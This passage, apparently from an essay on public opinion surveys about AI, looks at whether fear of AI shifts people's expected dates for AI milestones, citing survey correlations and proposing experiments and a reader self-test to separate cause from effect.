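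The Swedish survey offers a clue about whether fear makes people expect events sooner. If it does, it should affect the dates they give for frightening events more than the dates for welcome ones. But among people who expected both events being compared, the date for uncontrollable superintelligence was about as closely correlated with the date for much better living standards (0.53) as with the date for mass unemployment (0.51). This suggests that many people have a general sense of how fast AI is moving and apply it to good and bad outcomes alike. Some of the correlation may exist only because certain respondents kept ticking the same box.

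People also worry about AI for reasons other than expecting extinction. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, worry was more strongly associated with expecting AI to do net harm than with expecting it to cause extinction within 50 years. Surveys taken at one moment can't separate cause from effect in any of these links.

To test whether the dates people expect cause worry, researchers could give randomly chosen people a convincing account of faster or slower progress, then measure both their dates and their worry. To test the reverse, they could show some people a frightening account of what AI might do, without mentioning speed, and then ask everyone when they expect robots to run a factory alone. If the frightened group gave different dates from the others, fear would have caused the difference. Following the same people for several years would show whether worry or dates usually changed first,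 though something else could still have caused both changes. An oversubscribed course on AI safety could settle Field's question by admitting applicants by lottery and surveying all applicants a year later.

Readers can try a rough version of the second test on themselves by estimating two dates. The first is when robots could make and deliver chocolate bars with no human help, including the work on the cocoa farms and in the power stations. The second is when robots could keep AI running without people. Keeping AI running is harder because it includes running chip factories. Anyone who gives it the earlier date has probably let the subject's importance, or their fear of it, affect the estimate.
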